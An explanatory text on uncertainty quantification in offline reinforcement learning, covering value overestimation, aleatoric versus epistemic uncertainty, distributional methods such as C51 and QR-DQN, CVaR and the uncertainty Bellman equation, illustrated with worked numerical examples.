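# Uncertainty quantification for reinforcement learning with limited data

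## Learning to act from a limited record of experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose sequences of actions from the rewards that follow them. Usually the system learns by repeatedly acting, observing the result and adjusting. Some settings rule this out. A hospital, for example, will not let a half-trained program try treatments on patients, but it does have a record of past treatments and their outcomes. *Offline reinforcement learning* is the attempt to learn a good way of acting from such a fixed record, with no new interaction during training. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give medicine as a case where this may be the only workable approach.

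No such record is complete. Some treatments appear thousands of times, some twice and some never, so a system that learns from the record needs to know how reliable each of its predictions is. Uncertainty quantification is the set of methods for estimating this reliability numerically.

### The decision problem

The usual formal description is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a *state* s, which contains everything relevant about the situation, such as a patient's readings or the joint angles of a robot. The system takes an *action* a, receives a number called the *reward*, r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′. The move may be random, so the *transition probabilities* T(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* π is a rule for acting, where π(a | s) is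 the probability that it picks action a in state s.

The *return* is the sum of all rewards from some point on, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return in the real environment.

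The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s first and following the policy afterwards. Most algorithms estimate Q, because comparing the Q-values of the actions available in a state shows which one to take. The *Bellman equation* ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

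Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the average of Q(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that the policy would choose in s′.

Take a machine that is either working or broken, with γ = 0.9. A slow step earns 1 and never breaks it. A fast step earns 2 but breaks the machine with probability 0.2, and a broken machine earns nothing ever after. Under the policy "always slow", V(working) = 1 + 0.9 × V(working), which gives V(working) = 10. One fast step followed by slow running is then worth

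Q(working, fast) = 2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 9.2.

The slow step is worth 10, so it is the better choice even though its immediate reward is half as large. The best possible policy satisfies the same equation, except that V(s′), the average over actions, is replaced by the maximum, maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

### Learning from recorded transitions

Anyone who knew T and r could solve these equations directly. A learner has only recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, therefore uses the one next state that actually occurred in place of the average over next states, and its own current estimates in place of the true Q-values. The result is the *temporal-difference target*:

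y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, a) a small step towards y and repeats this over many transitions. When a neural network represents Q, training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and y. The reward in y comes from the data, but the second term is the learner's own estimate, which causes much of the difficulty in the subject.

In the offline setting, the transitions come from a fixed dataset, and the rule that chose the actions in it is the *behaviour policy*. This policy is often unknown, as when the data are hospital records of physicians' treatment decisions. *Data coverage* is how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. It depends on the policy as well as the dataset, so a log of cautious driving covers a cautious policy much better than a racing policy. *From Static Policies to Adaptive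 Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this idea precise by defining the support of a state as the set of actions whose share of the records at that state exceeds a small threshold. A state that never occurs in the data has empty support. Epistemic uncertainty (ignorance of the environment's true probabilities and rewards, as opposed to chance in the environment itself) remains large outside the support.

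*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a widely used benchmark, includes examples of more than one way in which data can be limited. It provides fixed datasets for simulated tasks, and simulators for measuring how well a learned policy performs. Each policy's normalised score is 100 × (average return − random return) / (expert return − random return), so a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

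*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the score, with reference returns of −280.18 and 12,135 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. A policy with a return of 4,196 on that task scores 36.1. These returns are undiscounted.

The simplest way data can be limited is that there are few records. For each task with a simulated robot hand, D4RL includes a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations, which total between 5,000 and 11,310 steps depending on the task. When Fu and colleagues tested several methods on the human data in 2020, none scored above 0.2 on the task of picking up and moving a ball, and simply copying the recorded actions scored 0.0. Copying scored 101.3 when given a million steps from a trained expert policy, but that dataset had a different demonstrator as well as more data.

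A dataset can also be large but narrow. D4RL's "medium" dataset for HalfCheetah holds a million steps, all from one policy whose training was stopped partway. Although this is plenty of evidence about how that policy runs, it provides very little about what would happen if the robot moved differently, and another million steps from the same policy would barely help.

Some settings allow a limited number of new trials after the offline stage, such as a few hours on the real robot, and the learner has to choose those trials well. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that policies with no estimate of their epistemic uncertainty tend to be overconfident, settle on mediocre behaviour and explore poorly once trials begin.

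### Why errors matter more than in ordinary prediction

An image classifier is usually applied to images much like those it was trained on, so its average error on held-out data is a fair guide to its performance. Held-out error is less reliable in offline reinforcement learning, because a learned policy can improve on the behaviour policy only by acting differently, and it then reaches situations that the data represent poorly.

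Levine and colleagues use a result about imitation to show why learning only from recorded data is harder. Suppose that every recorded state is labeled with the correct action, and that a policy trained on these labels errs at a rate ε on states like the recorded ones. Over H steps, the best available upper bound on its number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the policy can instead visit states itself and receive correct labels there, the bound grows as Hε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake, ignoring constants. The first bound is larger because one early mistake can take the policy to unfamiliar states, where the 1% error rate no longer applies.

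A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value also tends to overestimate that value. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54 because it belongs to the action with the highest error. This average is 0.85 with three actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

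Statisticians and decision analysts know this as the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the choice need not be bad, even though the estimate of what it will yield is too high. With ten equal actions, the overestimate does no harm because no other choice would be better. It does harm when some actions are better known than others, because picking the highest estimate then favours the actions whose values are least certain. If there is an eleventh action worth 1, and the data determine its value exactly, the chance that at least one of the ten worthless actions looks better is about 82%.

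The highest estimate can be too high even when errors are not normal or independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if m actions have equal true values, and the errors of their estimates sum to zero with mean square C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, that is at least a third of a unit. They also showed that overestimation can occur without noise. In one demonstration, they gave ten actions identical true values and fitted a curve to each action, using exact values at a different handful of states. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves that could pass through every sampled point did worse between the points, which suggests that a bigger network may not fix the problem.

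The temporal-difference target then passes the error back to earlier states. If the value of a state's best action is overestimated by 1.54, the target for an action that leads to that state is too high by 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.39, and part of that excess passes to the states before it.

The machine from earlier shows how bad this can get. Suppose the record contains five fast steps and, by luck, none of them broke the machine, which happens about one time in three. The target for a fast step is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, which is higher than the 10 for a slow step. On the next pass the maximum is 11, so the target becomes 11.9. It becomes 12.71 on the pass after that, and the estimate eventually climbs to 20. The estimate for a slow step rises to 19, even though the record of slow steps is perfectly accurate. The learner therefore switches from always running slow, which is worth 10, to always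 running fast. It values the new policy at 20, but the true value is about 7.1.

One established remedy for overestimation is to choose the action with one Q-function and evaluate it with another, so that an overestimate in the first does not also inflate the evaluation. Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues built for neural networks, evaluates actions with an older copy of the same network. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that the two copies stay correlated and that overestimation persists. They instead trained two Q-functions on different samples, which reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. But those programs kept playing while they learned. If the record contains only five fast runs, all without a breakage, splitting them between two Q-functions gives neither one any data on breakages.

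Continued play lets a learner correct its errors. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a poor result and lowers the estimate. Levine and colleagues stress that a fixed dataset offers no such correction, while training keeps pushing the policy towards actions whose value the Q-function overestimates. They reproduce an experiment in which soft actor-critic, a standard online learning algorithm, was trained on fixed HalfCheetah data. The policy's real return rose and then collapsed during training, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse.

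The D4RL results are consistent with this. On the million-step "medium" dataset for HalfCheetah, Fu and colleagues measured −4.3 for offline soft actor-critic, which is worse than acting at random, against 36.1 for plain copying. On a dataset of the same size from a randomly initialised policy, soft actor-critic scored 30.5 and copying 2.1, probably because random behaviour is poor to imitate but samples a wider range of actions, leaving fewer for the Q-function to estimate without data. The advantage was much smaller on the random datasets for two other simulated robots, where soft actor-critic scored 4.1 and 11.3 against 1.6 and 8.6 for copying.

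### Penalty, bonus and interval

If the learner knew how uncertain each value estimate was, it could avoid actions with little data by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from each estimate and choosing the action with the highest result. In the example with eleven actions, subtracting two standard deviations cuts the chance of picking a worthless action from 82% to about 1%. This *penalty* is the basis of pessimism, which later sections develop through lower confidence bounds. The penalty works only if the estimated uncertainty is larger for the actions with little data.

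Where new trials are possible, the learner can add the same quantity as a *bonus*, so that it explores what it does not know. Russel (2019), in *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the learner tries actions that are less certain but may turn out to be very good. Unlike the accidental overestimation described above, which van Hasselt and colleagues observe in values that look certain, a bonus goes to actions that the learner has marked as uncertain, and it shrinks as evidence comes in. The bonus should reflect what the learner has yet to learn, rather than randomness in the outcomes. Lockwood and Si (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a learner drawn to randomness will keep returning to places where it has nothing left to learn.

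The third use is to report the uncertainty to whoever decides whether to deploy a proposed policy, normally as an interval for that policy's return. Russel gives the simplest rule for using the interval, which is to keep the current policy if the interval's lower end is below the current policy's return. The interval can also justify collecting more data before the decision.

A project that starts offline and later gets a few trials may want both a penalty that discourages uncertain actions and a bonus that encourages them. Ni and colleagues argue that heavy pessimism has a drawback in that case. Once offline training has reduced the probability of an unrecorded action to almost zero, the policy will rarely try it, even when a handful of trials would have shown it to be the best available.

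## Chance and ignorance as two kinds of uncertainty

Two drugs can be equally unpredictable for different reasons. If thousands of patients have taken one drug and half of them recovered, doctors can't predict whether it will help the next patient. They can't predict what an untried drug will do either, but they would learn a lot from a few trials of it and almost nothing from a few more trials of the familiar drug. A penalty for poorly supported actions, or a bonus for exploring them, therefore has to differ between the two drugs.

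*Aleatoric uncertainty*, named after the Latin word for dice, comes from chance in the environment and remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of those probabilities and of the rewards. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails, but they can look up the word's meaning in a dictionary.

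A single probability cannot distinguish chance from ignorance. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, a learner who considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does a learner who knows that the coin is fair. To tell these cases apart, a learner needs a probability distribution over possible environments as well as a prediction within each one.

### Splitting variance and entropy

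Let Y be the outcome to predict, D the data, and θ the unknown facts about the environment, such as a drug's true success rate. The learner starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the values θ might have. The data turn it into a *posterior*, which gives more weight to values that fit the data. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use the law of total variance to separate the two kinds of uncertainty:

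Var(Y | D) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

The outer expectation and variance are taken over the posterior of θ. The first term, the aleatoric uncertainty, is the variance that would remain if the learner knew θ, averaged over that posterior. The second term, the epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the predicted mean varies with θ.

Variance needs numerical outcomes. For categories, the usual measure is *entropy*, H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log P(y), which is 0 for a certain outcome and log 2 for a fair coin, or about 0.693 with natural logarithms. Entropy splits in the same way:

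H(Y | D) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ | D)

The last term is the *mutual information* between the outcome and θ, which is the average amount by which learning θ would reduce the entropy of the outcome. It is the most common measure of epistemic uncertainty in machine learning.

Suppose an action either succeeds (Y = 1) or fails (Y = 0), and the learner initially considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the learner's probability of success on the next trial is m = (s + 1)/(n + 2). The total variance is m(1 − m), and the epistemic part is m(1 − m)/(n + 3).

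| Trials so far | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 2 successes in 4 | 0.25 | 0.214 | 0.036 | 0.693 | 0.076 |
| 200 successes in 400 | 0.25 | 0.2494 | 0.0006 | 0.693 | 0.0012 |

The predicted probability is 1/2 in every row, and neither total changes. The epistemic part, however, falls from 1/3 of the variance to 1/7 and then to 1/403. A learner that used only the total would treat an untried action the same as one tried 400 times.

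The estimate of the aleatoric part also changes, although the environment does not. If the true success rate is 1/2, the variance due to chance is 0.25 from the start, and 0.167 is only the learner's early estimate.

The same formulas apply to the machine that has a 0.2 probability of breaking on each fast step. After five fast steps without a breakage, Q-learning behaved as if breakage were impossible. A learner with a uniform prior would estimate the probability of breakage at 1/7, with an epistemic standard deviation of about 0.12, so the true rate of 0.2 would remain quite plausible.

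### Uncertainty that more data do not remove

In the table, epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more trials, while the uncertainty due to chance remains. Many authors define epistemic uncertainty by this pattern, as whatever uncertainty more data would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe it as the reducible part of the total. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, expect an agent to grow more epistemically confident about an environment's states as it trains longer in that environment.

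*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, attaches conditions to the claim. Theory guarantees the reduction only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the data cover the possible inputs well enough and the learning algorithm is flexible enough to represent the truth. Offline datasets often fail the condition on coverage. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small example to show how completely the definition can then fail:

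1. Inputs belong to region 0 or region 1, and all the training data come from region 0.
2. One flip of a fair coin fixes a hidden number J, which is either 0 or 1.
3. In region 0, every label is a fresh coin flip that has nothing to do with J.
4. In region 1, every label equals J.
5. The learner has to predict a label in region 1.

Labels in region 0 look the same whichever value J has, so data from that region leave both values of J equally likely, however large the dataset. The entropy of the prediction for a label in region 1 therefore stays at log 2. Knowing J would make that label perfectly predictable, so the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term, which is the mutual information between the label and J, is log 2. A single label from region 1 reveals J and reduces the epistemic term to zero.

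In offline reinforcement learning, region 1 corresponds to an action that the behaviour policy never takes. Suppose a hospital has always given a standard drug, which works half the time, and a new drug works either always or never. If the standard drug's results provide no information about the new drug, ten million more records of the standard drug won't help the doctors learn whether the new one works, but treating one patient with the new drug will show them.

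Young also analyses a noisy version, in which the new drug works for either 90% or 10% of patients. Chance then accounts for 0.325 of the 0.693, and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic, regardless of the number of existing records. One trial of the new drug lowers the epistemic term to about 0.146 on average, and Young's upper bound on it is below 0.007 after ten trials.

Much the same happens when the behaviour policy takes the action very rarely. If doctors give the new drug to one patient in 10,000, Young's bounds imply that, on average, at least a quarter of the epistemic term remains after the first 7,800 records. With 100,000 records, including about ten patients on the new drug, the term falls below 0.02.

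More data from the same range can increase the epistemic term. In another of Young's examples, two hypotheses agree within the range of the data and differ only outside it. Additional data from inside the range can't show which hypothesis is right, but they make each hypothesis's prediction for a point just outside the range more precise, so the two predictions overlap less. The epistemic term therefore rose from 0.0115 with 2 data points to 0.0145 with 32.

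Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a *sample-reducible* part, which more data from the same source would remove, and a *mechanism-reducible* part, which only data from a different source would remove. One could object that "reducible" always meant reducible by some kind of data. Young replies that reducibility then depends on which data one can collect, which is the paper's own conclusion. Many working systems also rely on the stricter meaning, for instance when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more samples from the usual source.

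In Young's example, familiar actions carry no information about unfamiliar ones, and a real problem resembles it only to the extent that the same is true there. A neural network generalises from one action to another whether or not the environment justifies it, so its estimated uncertainty about the new drug may shrink as records of the standard drug accumulate. This is reasonable only if the drugs work in similar ways, and records that never include the new drug cannot show whether they do. Young also found that disagreement among separately trained networks, a common estimate of epistemic uncertainty, can collapse while the true value stays the same.

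### A boundary that depends on the model

Engineers argued about these categories before machine learning researchers adopted them. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. The label therefore depends on the modeller as well as on the world. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the paper's statement that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

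Even uncertainty about a coin flip can be reclassified from chance to ignorance. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) note in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. They treat uncertainty as epistemic if the available experiments can reduce it, so a better instrument changes which uncertainty counts as epistemic.

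A genetic test can reduce the apparent randomness in a drug's effect. Suppose that the drug works for 90% of patients who carry a certain gene and 10% of those who do not, and that half of all patients carry it. Without the test, each patient has a 50% chance of success, and the outcome has a variance of 0.25. With the test, the variance within each group is 0.09, a reduction of 0.16. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, states the general rule that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more measurements per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The extra measurements can also increase epistemic uncertainty, because the learner must now estimate two success rates from the same number of records.

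Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance does not always depend on the model. Haußmann and colleagues point out that in standard quantum mechanics, radioactive decay is random by physical law, so no richer model would remove the randomness. In hospital records, though, much of what a learner treats as chance probably comes from things that nobody measured.

A National Academies Press review of earthquake hazard analysis questions whether decisions require separating chance from ignorance, since the epistemic part (ignorance) depends on which models the analyst selects.

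### Whether to keep the two categories

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) proposes replacing the two terms because researchers use them for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to randomness in the process that generated the training data, randomness in the data used for evaluation, the average-entropy term in the formula above, or the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data. These quantities can all differ. For example, the aleatoric variance in the table is 0.167 before any trials, but after infinite trials it would be somewhere between 0 and 0.25, depending on the action's true success rate.

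The word "epistemic" has similar problems. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that knows a success rate is either 0 or 1 but not which. Epistemic uncertainty measured by mutual information is then at its maximum, because the two remaining hypotheses make opposite predictions. Other researchers tie epistemic uncertainty to the number of hypotheses that remain, which makes it almost minimal here. Mutual information seems the better guide for deciding whether to try the action, since one trial would reveal the success rate.

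The two kinds of uncertainty may also be hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues report experiments by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The two estimates ranked the inputs in nearly the same order, which suggests that the methods did little to distinguish chance from ignorance.

Bickford Smith and colleagues start instead from a decision and a *loss function*, which measures how bad each choice would be given the truth. They measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best choice under the learner's current beliefs. This expected loss is the variance if the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy if the task is to state a probability distribution and the loss is −log of the probability given to the true outcome. The reducible part is the expected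 drop in this quantity after infinitely more data. Defining it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data.

The value of reducing epistemic uncertainty can depend heavily on the decision being made. Suppose a doctor must choose between an established drug and an untried one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the established drug works half the time, learning the untried drug's exact rate before choosing would raise the expected chance of success from 0.5 to 0.625. If the established drug works 90% of the time, the same knowledge would raise it only from 0.9 to 0.905. The epistemic variance of the untried drug's success rate is 0.083 in both cases.

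The two terms are still useful if whoever uses them states the model and the permitted data. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the words convey the rough intention behind a method, but ask authors to define them each time. In the offline setting, that would mean saying how far the uncertainty would fall with more records from the same behaviour policy, and how far it would fall with a few trials of other actions.

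Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider the distinction relative to a model but still defend it as useful, because it shows where further work could reduce uncertainty. More importantly, they argue, ignorance can make random events dependent on one another. Suppose 100 patients all receive the same drug. If the doctor knows that its success rate is 1/2, the number of recoveries has a standard deviation of 5. If the doctor starts from a uniform prior and has seen no trials, the standard deviation is about 29, because a low success rate would affect all 100 patients at once. It falls to about 19 after 2 successes in 4 trials, and to 5.6 after 200 in 400. The variance for any single patient is 0.25 in every case, so ignoring the distinction would badly understate the risk of treating many people.

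Experiments on choosing new data also support keeping the distinction. Bickford Smith and colleagues compared total entropy with a form of mutual information for choosing which examples to label next. Mutual information tended to predict less well how much uncertainty would eventually disappear, but using it to select examples produced more accurate models. They suggest that it tracks what a model will learn from the next few observations, which is what matters when only a few examples can be labelled.

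### Wrong models and hidden confounders

Both decompositions assume that the prior covers the true environment. If it does not, the epistemic term can shrink to zero while the predictions remain wrong.

Suppose that the hospital's records include the result of the genetic test, but the learner's model has a single success rate for everyone. After 200 successes in 400 trials, the learner estimates that rate as 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.025, although no patient has a success rate close to 0.5. More records would only make the learner more confident in this estimate. The variance of 0.16 that the gene would explain is included in the aleatoric term.

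Kirchhof and colleagues report that researchers disagree over whether error from a wrong model class is aleatoric or epistemic. Some count as aleatoric everything that the best model in the chosen class would leave unexplained. Others count only what no model could explain from the recorded features, which makes the 0.16 epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat a wrong model class as a source of epistemic uncertainty, as do Haußmann and colleagues. This fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of the true probabilities, but the error remains hard to measure. To measure it, a learner would have to compare whole classes of models, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider infeasible in practice. A very flexible model, such as a large neural network, makes a wrong class less likely but needs more data to fit well.

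*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses a third name, *ontological uncertainty*, for doubt about the choice of variables, categories and model class. The separate name at least discourages readers from taking a small epistemic term as evidence that the model is right. Haußmann and colleagues raise the related problem that conditions may change after data collection ends, as when a hospital begins to treat a different population. More of the old records would not help, and whether an uncertainty estimate rises after such a change depends on the method.

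A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded variable that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose the records omit the genetic test, but the doctors knew the results and gave the drug mainly to patients likely to benefit, so that 90% of recipients carried the gene. The success rate in the records is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but a policy of giving the drug to everyone would succeed only half the time. More records from the same doctors bring the estimate closer to 0.82 and the epistemic term closer to zero. If the doctors had chosen recipients at random, the missing test would have made each patient's outcome harder to predict, but the average of 0.5 would have been correct.

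The confounder violates the assumption that the state contains everything relevant. The resulting error is epistemic, since the learner is wrong about a probability, but the computed epistemic term omits it. A more cautious learner could use a prior over how strongly some hidden variable influenced the doctors' choices. As in Young's example, its epistemic term would then stay above zero no matter how many records it received, until someone recorded the gene or assigned the drug at random.

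## How uncertainty accumulates over a sequence of decisions

A return adds up rewards over many steps, so good and bad luck partly cancel, as they do across the 100 patients given the same drug. But a wrong probability causes an error in the same direction at every step that depends on it, so the errors add up.

A learner therefore needs a way to carry each kind of uncertainty from later states back to earlier ones. Researchers have developed a recursion for each, both modelled on the Bellman equation.

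### The distribution of returns

A Q-function records only the average return. *Distributional reinforcement learning* estimates the whole distribution of returns that chance can produce. If Z(s, a) is the random return after taking action a in state s, then

Z(s, a) =ᵈ r(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′)

where =ᵈ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, and s′ and a′ are the random next state and action. This is the distributional Bellman equation, and averaging both sides gives the ordinary one. For the machine that breaks on a fifth of fast steps, one fast step followed by slow running returns 11 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2. The mean is the familiar 9.2, and the standard deviation is 3.6.

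The variance of the return has a recursion of its own, which Sobel published in 1982. When r(s, a) is a fixed number, it is

Var Z(s, a) = γ² Var Q(s′, a′) + γ² E[Var Z(s′, a′)]

The first term is the variance that the next step adds, and the second is the average variance of what follows. The discount factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². Always running the machine fast gives a variance of 18.8, or a standard deviation of 4.3 around the mean of 7.1.

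A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so practical methods restrict its form. C51, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in 2017, uses a histogram with fixed positions. As *Plasticine* (2025) sets out, the possible returns, or *atoms*, lie at equal distances between a chosen minimum and maximum, and a neural network outputs a probability for each. The name refers to the 51 atoms in the original version. *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the steps for learning from one recorded transition:

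1. Find the action with the highest mean return in the next state.
2. Take the predicted distribution for that action, multiply every atom by γ and add the observed reward.
3. Move the shifted atoms back onto the fixed positions. Each one's probability goes to its two nearest positions, with more going to the nearer.
4. Adjust the network to bring its prediction for the recorded state and action closer to this target. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

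Suppose there are only five atoms, at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the network already predicts a return of exactly 10 for slow running. A fast step without a breakage gives a shifted atom at 11, and step 3 puts 80% of its probability on 10 and 20% on 15. A breakage gives a shifted atom at 2, and step 3 puts 60% of its probability on 0 and 40% on 5. If a fifth of the recorded fast steps end in a breakage, the network learns the correct mean of 9.2, but its standard deviation is 4.2 instead of 3.6. A finer grid reduces this distortion, but someone still has to choose the range in advance.

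Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) reversed the arrangement in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and learns the positions, so nobody has to choose a range. With five positions, each has a probability of 1/5, and the network learns the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the return. For the single fast step, these are 2, 11, 11, 11 and 11, which average exactly 9.2.

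To learn the quantile at level τ, QR-DQN uses an asymmetric penalty on the error u, which is the target minus the estimate:

ρ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) points out that higher quantiles give more weight to positive errors. At τ = 0.9, the loss for an estimate that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate that minimizes the loss has about 10% of the targets above it.

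The theory took longer to settle than the algorithms. Bellemare and co-authors had proved that, for a fixed policy, applying the distributional Bellman equation shrinks the Wasserstein distance between any two candidate sets of distributions by a factor of γ. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Dabney and colleagues proved a matching convergence result for quantiles, but observe that C51's training does not minimise this distance. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, then connected the categorical approach to another measure, the Cramér distance, and proved that sample-based versions of the approach converge.

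On Atari games, QR-DQN's median score was 33% higher than C51's. Both algorithms chose the action with the highest mean return, so any gains over ordinary Q-learning did not come from avoiding risk. Predicting the whole distribution of returns may simply train a better network.

### Choosing by risk

A return distribution does allow a learner to avoid risk if its user wants that. A sure reward of 5 and a fair gamble between 0 and 10 have the same Q-value, but someone who could not afford to end up with nothing would take the sure reward. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, expresses this preference. At level α, it is the average return in the worst fraction α of cases:

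CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(v) dv

where F⁻¹(v) is the return at quantile v. The sure reward has a CVaR of 5 at every level. The gamble's CVaR is 0 for any α up to 0.5, about 3.3 at α = 0.75, and 5 at α = 1, where CVaR becomes the ordinary mean. A quantile network makes it easy to estimate, by averaging the lowest positions.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation is a cruder alternative because it also penalises better-than-expected outcomes. A gamble between 5 and 15 has the same standard deviation as one between 0 and 10, yet it never pays less than a guaranteed 5.

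In a sequential problem, applying CVaR to each step can give a more pessimistic value than applying it to the whole return. If two independent gambles each pay 0 or 10 with equal probability, their total is 0, 10 or 20, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the worst half of these totals averages 5. Taking the worst half of each gamble separately gives a total of 0, because it in effect assumes bad luck both times.

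### A precise distribution can be wrong

All of this assumes that the learned distribution is accurate. Suppose a dataset contains two plays of the fair gamble and both paid 10, which happens one time in four. The distribution that best fits the data puts all its probability on 10. Its standard deviation is 0 and its CVaR is 10 at every level, so even an extremely risk-averse learner would prefer the gamble to the sure 5.

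If the two plays had instead paid 0 and 10, the fitted distribution would be right, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation would be the same after 2,000 plays split evenly between the two payouts. The spread of a return distribution therefore doesn't show how much data supports it. Dabney and colleagues say that the distribution captures the randomness in returns and is not designed to capture uncertainty about the value function.

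### The uncertainty Bellman equation

A learner could measure its uncertainty about a value by drawing possible environments from its posterior and solving for the Q-values in each. The variance of Q(s, a) across the draws is its *posterior variance*. This method is rarely practical in large problems because the exact posterior is intractable. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue et al., 2017) derives a recursion that gives an upper bound on the posterior variance.

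Hats mark quantities from one draw, and T̄ is the transition probability averaged over the posterior. Leaving out discounting for now, every draw satisfies

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) Q̂(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states and actions. The derivation assumes that no state occurs twice in an episode, and that mean rewards lie in a known range, so that no Q-value can exceed some number Q_max in size. It also relies on the learner's beliefs about different states and actions being independent. It then proceeds as follows:

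1. Because the beliefs are independent, the variance of Q̂(s, a) is the variance of r̂(s, a) plus the variance of the sum.
2. The sum is a weighted average over next states and actions. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so an average of the variances of the separate branches gives an upper bound.
3. Within each branch, the variance divides into a part from the transition probability and a part from the next Q-value. The first part contains the square of the next Q-value, and replacing this with Q_max² can only increase it.

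The result is an inequality for the posterior variance. Turning it into an equality defines a new quantity u, and this is the uncertainty Bellman equation:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σ T̄(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) u(s′, a′)

ν(s, a) = Var r̂(s, a) + Q_max² Σₛ′ Var T̂(s′ | s, a) / T̄(s′ | s, a)

The term ν is the *local uncertainty*, which depends only on the learner's information about this state and action. After the last step of an episode, u and the true variance are both zero. By backward induction, u is at least as large as the true variance at every earlier step. With discounting, the uncertainty from the next step onwards is multiplied by γ².

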